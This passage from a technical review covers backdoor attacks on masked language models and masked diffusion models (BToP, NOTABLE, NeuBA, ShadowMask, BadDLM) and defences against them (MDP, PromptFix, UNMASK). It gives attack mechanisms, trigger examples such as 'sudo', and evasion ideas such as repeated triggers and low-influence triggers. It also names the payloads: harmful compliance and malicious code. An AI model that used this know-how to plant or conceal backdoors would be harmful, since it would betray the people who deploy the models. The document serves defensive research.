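The theorem covers a simplified filter that measures changes in divergence from one example. The filter the researchers tested measures changes in the ranking of many examples, and the theorem doesn't cover it because a ranking needs at least two. The simplified filter becomes less sensitive as texts get longer. In a 100-token review, the strong trigger above gives a standard deviation of only 0.25. Masking a fifth of the words avoids this problem because it hides a single-token trigger in about a fifth of the trials, whatever the length of the text.

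Both versions assume that hiding the trigger removes its effect. If an attacker inserted three copies of "cf" and any one could activate the backdoor, hiding a random fifth of the words would cover all three in only 0.8% of trials. About two-thirds of the time, none of 50 trials would hide all three. The MDP experiments used one trigger per input, so they didn't test the filter against repeated triggers.

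### MDP's results

The experiments used RoBERTa-large with trainable prompts and 16 examples per class. The attackers were stronger than BToP's or NOTABLE's because they had the user's full training set and planted backdoors for a known label. Four of the five datasets had two classes, and the other had six. Average text lengths ranged from 10 to 24 words across the datasets.

The table gives the share of triggered inputs that each filter missed, averaged over the datasets.

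| Trigger and attack | ONION | RAP | MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word (BadNets) | 20.7% | 45.5% | 4.6% |
| Whole sentence (AddSent) | 30.9% | 48.4% | 6.7% |
| Rare words tied to the model's first layers (LWP) | 17.2% | 49.4% | 5.4% |
| Rare word with a poisoned input vector (EP) | 9.0% | 50.0% | 5.7% |
| Several words in a natural sentence (SOS) | 55.2% | 51.6% | 2.5% |

MDP missed at most 10.9% of triggered inputs and had a false-alarm rate of at most about 5.5%. A fourth filter, STRIP, replaces some of an input's words and flags inputs whose predictions stay unusually stable, but it missed 81% of triggered inputs on average. The paper suggests that few-shot users have too few examples to set up the older filters properly. RAP, for instance, has to train its added word on the same 16 examples per class.

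The paper's claim that MDP missed the fewest triggered inputs in every test is slightly overstated. ONION missed fewer in three of the 25 combinations of attack and dataset, although in one of these it raised about twice as many false alarms as MDP.

The filter depended on the full word predictions. When it measured only how much the classifier's confidence in its label varied under masking, it missed between 9.8% and 83.1% of triggered inputs.

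MDP was also weaker with prompts made of real words. On MR, a set of film-review sentences, it missed 14.5% to 32.8% of triggered inputs with these prompts, compared with 3.0% to 10.9% with trainable soft prompts. The paper attributes the difference to training, which can adjust soft prompts more freely to keep clean predictions stable. This weakness is relevant to BToP and NOTABLE, whose main experiments use hand-written prompts.

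### Whether MDP would catch BToP or NOTABLE

The MDP experiments include neither attack. The paper leaves BToP to later work and, like Mei and colleagues, overstates how much BToP depends on a particular template.

The argument behind the filter should also apply to BToP. Masking ordinary words should barely change the prediction while the trigger is visible, but masking the trigger should restore the text's normal prediction. The filter doesn't require the attacker's target label, and it compares whole word distributions, which a fixed target vector should disturb strongly. But it measures only the order of the distances to the stored examples. If the attacker's vector put those examples in nearly the same order as the clean text does, the filter would detect little change.

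NOTABLE should cause a similar jump when its anchor words indicate a different label than the text does. Its triggered outputs can vary more than BToP's, but MDP doesn't require them to be identical.

MDP may have more trouble with clean inputs in yes-or-no questions and inference tasks, where masking a word such as "not" can change the correct answer. Predictions on clean inputs would then vary more, and the defender would have to raise the threshold or accept more false alarms. MDP's experiments cover only single-sentence classification, while BToP and NOTABLE also attack longer texts, and NOTABLE attacks sentence pairs as well.

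### Repair with clean task data

Further fine-tuning on clean examples is the simplest repair, and the best-tested one for backdoors at [MASK]. Both BToP and NOTABLE usually still worked after the amounts of clean fine-tuning that researchers tried. Wei and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues in which triggers lost much of their effect once the training set exceeded 32,000 examples, which is 1,000 times as many as a few-shot user has for a two-class task.

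Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the model to recover lost accuracy. Finding inactive neurons requires text but no labels, so a few-shot user could use Wikipedia sentences. Deciding how many neurons to remove is harder, because with only 32 labelled reviews, each extra mistake lowers the measured accuracy by about three percentage points, and the user can't distinguish slight damage from chance. Pruning would also miss a backdoor that shares neurons with ordinary language processing.

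Distillation trains the suspect model to imitate a cleaner one. A method called NAD fine-tunes the backdoored model on clean data while training it to match the internal patterns of a teacher model. The user needs enough clean text and a teacher without the same backdoor. Someone who already has a trustworthy copy of RoBERTa-large could build the classifier on that copy instead. Creating a teacher by fine-tuning the suspect model is again limited by the shortage of labelled data.

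The papers on BToP, NOTABLE and LMSanitator report no trials of pruning or distillation against mask-output backdoors. Wei and colleagues reject both methods for prompt-tuning because the methods change the pretrained weights. A user who serves many tasks from one frozen model would have to either store a separate repaired copy or retrain the prompts for the repaired model.

### Resetting layers and continuing pretraining

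A user could reset some of the model's layers to random weights and retrain them. One layer of RoBERTa-large has about 12.6 million weights, far too many to relearn from 32 examples. The user would also have to know which layers hold the backdoor. Resetting only the top layers could miss a backdoor in the first layers. Resetting only the prediction head would leave BToP's fixed mask representation in place, and the new head would map it to a label.

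Continued pretraining on ordinary text better suits a user with few labeled examples, because masked-word prediction needs no labels. BToP's attacker used only 30,000 plain sentences, and a user can easily collect more. But ordinary sentences, like the user's clean examples, rarely contain the trigger.

A defender could insert random fragments into the text and train the model to predict the original missing words anyway. This would oppose the behaviour that BToP and NOTABLE teach. But BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so inserting one random token per sentence would take about 300,000 sentences to cover each token about ten times. Triggers made of several tokens would need a different search. Mei and colleagues propose a related idea, adversarial training during pretraining, but don't test it. The experiments on BToP, NOTABLE and LMSanitator also don't test layer resetting or continued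 pretraining as a repair.

### PromptFix

Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *PromptFix*, designed a repair for users with very few examples. It freezes the model and trains two sets of added vectors. One set, $t$, imitates a trigger, and the other, $p$, is a fixing prompt that should cancel the trigger's effect. For a text $x$ with correct label $y$ and a suspected target label $y'$, the method alternates between two goals:

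$$\min_t \mathcal{L}(f(p,t,x),y') \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_p \left[\mathcal{L}(f(p,t,x),y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLS}}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $\mathcal{L}$ is its classification loss. The first step searches for vectors that push the classifier's predictions towards the suspected label. The second adjusts the fixing prompt until those texts get their correct labels again. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLS}}$ keeps the [CLS] output for clean text close to its value without the fixing prompt. Repeating both steps lets the method find and cancel weaker versions of the backdoor without needing to identify the attacker's exact words.

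Zhang and colleagues tested PromptFix on 100 backdoored DistilBERT classifiers for Amazon reviews. They compared it with DBS, which reconstructs a trigger and then fine-tunes the model to ignore it.

| Repair | Accuracy, 2 examples | Attack success, 2 examples | Accuracy, 4 examples | Attack success, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 91.1% | 88.4% | 91.1% |
| DBS | 64.1% | 12.3% | 71.2% | 10.6% |
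| PromptFix | 75.9% | 15.9% | 75.2% | 10.6% |

PromptFix preserved more accuracy than DBS, but losing about 13 points could still make a classifier useless. More data helped. In a separate test on ten models with 20 examples per class, which is closer to the usual few-shot setting than two or four, accuracy was 81.5% and attack success was 6.8%.

The test most relevant to BToP used NeuBA, the attack that Xu and colleagues adapted. On a BERT-based SST-2 classifier, PromptFix lowered NeuBA's success rate from 60.8% to 10.3%, while accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.4%. ONION lowered NeuBA's success rate to 21.2%. PromptFix worked less well on backdoors with subtler triggers. One that responds to sentence structure still succeeded on 55.9% of inputs, and SOS, which needs several words together, succeeded on 72.1%. Hiding random words in several copies of the text and taking a vote lowered SOS's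 success rate to 31.2%.

Zhang and colleagues discuss BToP but report no trial of PromptFix against it. They note that the same BToP trigger can lead to different labels after different training runs, so a user can't fix one target label in the downloaded model. They propose training the fixing prompt together with the user's own soft prompt once the task and labels are known.

BToP would complicate repair with PromptFix, because its six triggers can force different labels in the same classifier. PromptFix normally selects the one label with the strongest evidence of a backdoor, so a user might have to repeat the process for every label and check that fixing one didn't expose another. For a cloze-prompt classifier, the loss term that protects clean behaviour would also have to compare outputs at [MASK] instead of [CLS].

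## Public models and current use of mask prediction

The experiments so far used models that researchers poisoned for their own tests. There is far less evidence on whether attackers distribute such models or how many people still get labels from a model's prediction at [MASK].

### Two backdoored models that anyone can download

In 2021, the researchers behind the NeuBA attack put poisoned copies of BERT and RoBERTa on their Tsinghua University group's Hugging Face account. One of them, thunlp's *neuba-roberta* (2021), first appeared in June. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* describes the attack in full and announces the models' release, so the upload was an open warning and not an incident.

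The two models also don't show a backdoor at [MASK], because NeuBA fixes the [CLS] output, which a new classifier head reads. Hugging Face lists them under "Fill-Mask", but that is the usual category for masked language models.

In the tests published with the models, NeuBA's triggers forced each label on 91.9% to 100% of inputs in three text tasks, after fine-tuning on 12,380 to 67,349 clean examples. The average in the *Patronus* experiments was far lower, at about 45%. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because the NeuBA researchers fine-tuned each model five times and reported the best result for each label.

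Wei and colleagues downloaded both models and ran 1,000 LMSanitator searches on each to recover the attacker's target vectors. They found all six in the RoBERTa model and five of six in the BERT model. They call this a real-world case study, but they knew beforehand that both models were poisoned. The test shows that the search works on another team's backdoors, with triggers as varied as "Kinnikuman" and "≈", but not how well it would distinguish an unknown poisoned model from clean ones.

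### What a file scan can detect

A public model can be harmful because its files contain code that runs on the user's computer, or because its weights contain a backdoor that only changes the model's answers.

The first danger comes mainly from pickle, a Python file format that can call functions when someone loads a file. Hugging Face therefore lists the functions and data types that a pickle file imports. In March 2025, the file page for thunlp's *neuba-bert* marked the small text files "Safe" and listed four imports for the 441 MB file of weights. All four are standard components for rebuilding a model's arrays of numbers. The backdoor is in the values of those numbers, so the list does not reveal it.

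Converting a model to another file format doesn't remove a backdoor in its weights. In May 2026, the only discussion on the page for thunlp's *neuba-bert* was a bot's offer of a copy in safetensors, a format that stores weights without executable code. The copy would be safer to load, but it would contain the same backdoored weights.

In April 2026, the main page for thunlp's *neuba-bert* had no model card, where publishers normally explain a model's purpose and risks, so a user would have to recognise the name "neuba" to know about the danger. The page showed 13 downloads in the previous month.

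### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

The BToP, NOTABLE and LMSanitator studies describe no attacks on real users. Even a complete absence of such reports would be weak evidence about how common these backdoors are.

A victim who doesn't know the trigger has few ways to notice the backdoor, because a spam message that gets through looks like an ordinary mistake.

Searching a whole repository would also be slow. At the speeds Wei and colleagues measured, running LMSanitator on 10,000 masked language models would take one graphics card between 49 and 111 days. If backdoors are rare, most alarms would be false, and the investigator would have no simple way to confirm which were real.

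Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million public models, about half of which have fewer than 200 total downloads each (Hugging Face, 2026). Few people are likely to have examined any one of these closely. But an unknown attacker would probably struggle to find victims, because the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads. The attacker would have to promote the poisoned model, imitate a trusted publisher or take over an established account.

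### Who still classifies with [MASK]

Research on cloze classification continued after the main attack papers. *It's All in The [MASK]* (Clavié, Cooper and Warner, 2025) presented ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, a masked language model with 395 million parameters that answers questions and classifies text by filling in a single [MASK]. The user writes an instruction, the text and a list of possible answers, followed by "Answer:" and the mask. When no single word describes an answer well, the model predicts a letter such as "A" or "B" instead.

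Clavié and colleagues started from ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, and trained it on 20 million examples with one-token answers. Without training on the test's questions, the model scored about 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects where guessing would score 25%. When the model was fine-tuned separately for each of a range of tasks, including news topic classification and emotion detection, reading the answer at [MASK] matched or beat using a new classifier head. RoBERTa-large did noticeably worse with the same method, so the result may depend on ModernBERT's more varied training text.

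They did not test backdoors, but their design would change an attacker's task. NOTABLE's anchor words, such as "good" and "yes", have no obvious connection to the letters "A" and "B". But an attacker who poisoned a model of this kind would know its answer format in advance and could tie triggers directly to the letters. A trigger that forced "A" would select whichever label the user listed first, though the attacker would have to query the classifier to learn which label that was. A user who relied on the model's existing abilities would not train it, so nothing would weaken the backdoor.

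Masked language models remain very popular. Clavié and colleagues write that BERT-type models account for most downloads from Hugging Face, and that the most widely used are still BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3, which date from 2018 to 2022. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads. This group includes every BERT and RoBERTa model in the attack experiments, but also many small models of other kinds.

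These figures don't show how many people use cloze prompts. Clavié and colleagues describe a new classifier head as the traditional choice, so most classifiers built on these models probably don't use the model's output at [MASK]. Other popular uses don't involve labels. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, found that the most downloaded model in July 2026 was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 255.4 million downloads. It turns sentences into vectors for search and comparison and doesn't fill in masks. Friedman also points out that downloads count file retrievals, and one automated system can retrieve the same file many times.

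Catalogue labels don't show how many cloze classifiers are deployed either. Microsoft's Azure catalogue offers Hugging Face's *roberta-large* specifically for filling in masks, but this describes only the downloaded model before anyone adapts it. The number of deployed cloze classifiers is therefore unknown and could be a small fraction of the masked language models in use.

### Backdoors in models that write by filling masks

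A newer use of mask prediction is in masked diffusion language models, which write whole passages. Two attacks on these models appeared in May 2026. Like BToP and NOTABLE, they make a trigger control what the model predicts at masked positions, but they let the attacker choose the exact words the user will see. The user may also run the released model unchanged, whereas a BERT user normally has to adapt the model first.

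BToP and NOTABLE change what the model should output at a mask. ShadowMask, the attack in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also changes the masking itself. In normal training, each token $x$ stays visible with probability $\alpha_t$ and otherwise becomes a mask $m$. In poisoned examples, a hidden token can become the trigger $g$ instead:

$$q(z_t \mid x) = \alpha_t\, x + (1-\alpha_t)\,[\rho\, g + (1-\rho)\, m]$$

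Here $z_t$ is the token the model sees, and $\rho$ is the share of hidden tokens that become triggers. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.4 and $\rho$ is 0.5, each token has a 40% chance of staying visible, a 30% chance of becoming the trigger and a 30% chance of becoming a mask. The model has to recover the attacker's text from the tokens that stay visible, so it learns to treat the trigger as a blank to fill with that text. In the experiments on a small model, $\rho$ was 1, so every hidden token in a poisoned example became the trigger.

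That model had 139 million parameters and was trained on either Wikipedia or web text. The researchers compared ShadowMask with ordinary data poisoning, which adds the same triggers and target text to the training examples but leaves the masking unchanged. An attack counted as successful only if the output began with the exact target text. The table gives the range over two datasets and two triggers.

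| Share of examples poisoned | ShadowMask | Ordinary data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 78.9–100% | 0–9.4% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 63.3–93.4% |
| 1% | 92.9–100% | 71.9–93.4% |
| 2.5% | 100% | 85.9–98.4% |

The advantage was largest when the attacker poisoned very little data. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a question-answering model, ShadowMask succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs. The share of clean questions the model answered well fell from 85.3% to 82.0%.

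Zhai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *BadDLM*, also alter the masking, but they hide the attacker's target words more often instead of using the trigger as a mask. If $r$ is the usual chance of hiding a word, the chance for a target word is

$$r_\lambda = \frac{r e^\lambda}{1-r+r e^\lambda}$$

With their setting of $\lambda = 1.8$, a word that training would normally hide 20% of the time is hidden about 60% of the time. The model therefore trains more often on producing the words that matter to the attacker.

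They fine-tuned two models on 4,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, with "sudo" as the trigger. The four attacks made the models mention Nike, write toxic and negative text, comply with harmful requests, or insert malicious code. Success rates ranged from 90.5% to 94.8%, compared with 38.5% to 53.8% for ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

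### Persistence after clean fine-tuning

Zhai and colleagues then fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean data, either general instructions or mathematics problems, for 15 epochs, three times as many as the attack had used. Attack success fell only slightly with either dataset. If they used batches of 32, as they did for the attack, 15 epochs on the 15,000 general instructions would make about 7,000 updates, compared with a few hundred in a typical few-shot run.

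The evidence for ShadowMask is thinner. The paper describes a test that continued training the small model on clean Wikipedia text for up to 75,000 steps, as many as in its original training. A harsher version directly opposed the backdoor by training the model to turn trigger tokens back into normal text. But the paper gives no success rates for either version. It concludes only that ShadowMask is "more persistent than standard data poisoning", which could be true even if clean training removed much of the backdoor.

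The paper reports results for two defences that change the user's prompt. Removing 5% of the prompt's words at random left attack success above 90% in most cases, about as expected, since this removes a one-word trigger only about 5% of the time. Having another model paraphrase the prompt lowered success from 100% to 94.9%. However, the trigger in this test was an emoji, which survived the paraphrase in the published example, so the result does not show that the backdoor responds to the prompt's meaning.

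None of these tests shows whether a backdoor survives cloze fine-tuning, because the clean training still taught the models to generate text rather than to choose between a few labels.

### Finding and removing the trigger

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, published in November 2026, tests its defence, UNMASK, against both attacks. Attack success averaged 95% before the defence. The study isn't an independent replication, because people who developed the two attacks also worked on it.

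UNMASK gives every word in the prompt two scores. The influence score measures how much the first predictions for the answer change when a mask replaces the word. The independence score measures how poorly the rest of the prompt explains the word:

$$\text{independence} = \frac{p_{\text{alone}}}{p_{\text{alone}} + p_{\text{context}}}$$

The model estimates the word's probability once with the whole prompt masked ($p_{\text{alone}}$) and once with the surrounding words visible ($p_{\text{context}}$). Suppose a user asks for code to sort a list, and an attacker has added "sudo". The word "list" might have a probability of 0.001 alone and 0.3 in context, which gives an independence score of 0.003. The word "sudo" might have probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001, which give a score of 0.75. Multiplying the two scores keeps suspicion low for words like "list", which legitimately affect the answer.

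Both parts are necessary. The influence score alone did no better than chance in one of the tests on LLaDA. With both parts, UNMASK had a detection rate of 99.3%, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven older methods. MDP, the filter that did best on few-shot classifiers, had detection rates of only 2% to 49% on the eight models poisoned with BadDLM. The researchers had to adapt MDP to generated text, so these results don't count against its use on classifiers.

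UNMASK caught every triggered input even when the trigger was a common word ("please", "given" or "function"). To avoid detection, an attacker could train the trigger to have less influence on the first predictions, but in the one attack tested this way, the success rate fell from 82% to 6%.

Once UNMASK has found a trigger, the defender can remove the backdoor. A frozen copy of the model makes predictions for 512 clean prompts, and the defender trains a second copy to make the same predictions when the prompts contain the trigger. This requires no labels or clean reference model. Average attack success fell from 95% to 1%, while the average quality of clean answers went from 3.57 to 3.56 on a five-point scale. The largest drop in quality for a single model was from 3.76 to 3.38.

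A defender who knows the trigger can repair the model with far less work than one who must insert thousands of random fragments and hope to include the trigger. But UNMASK finds triggers in prompts, not in the downloaded weights, so the defender can't begin the repair until an attacker has used the trigger at least once.
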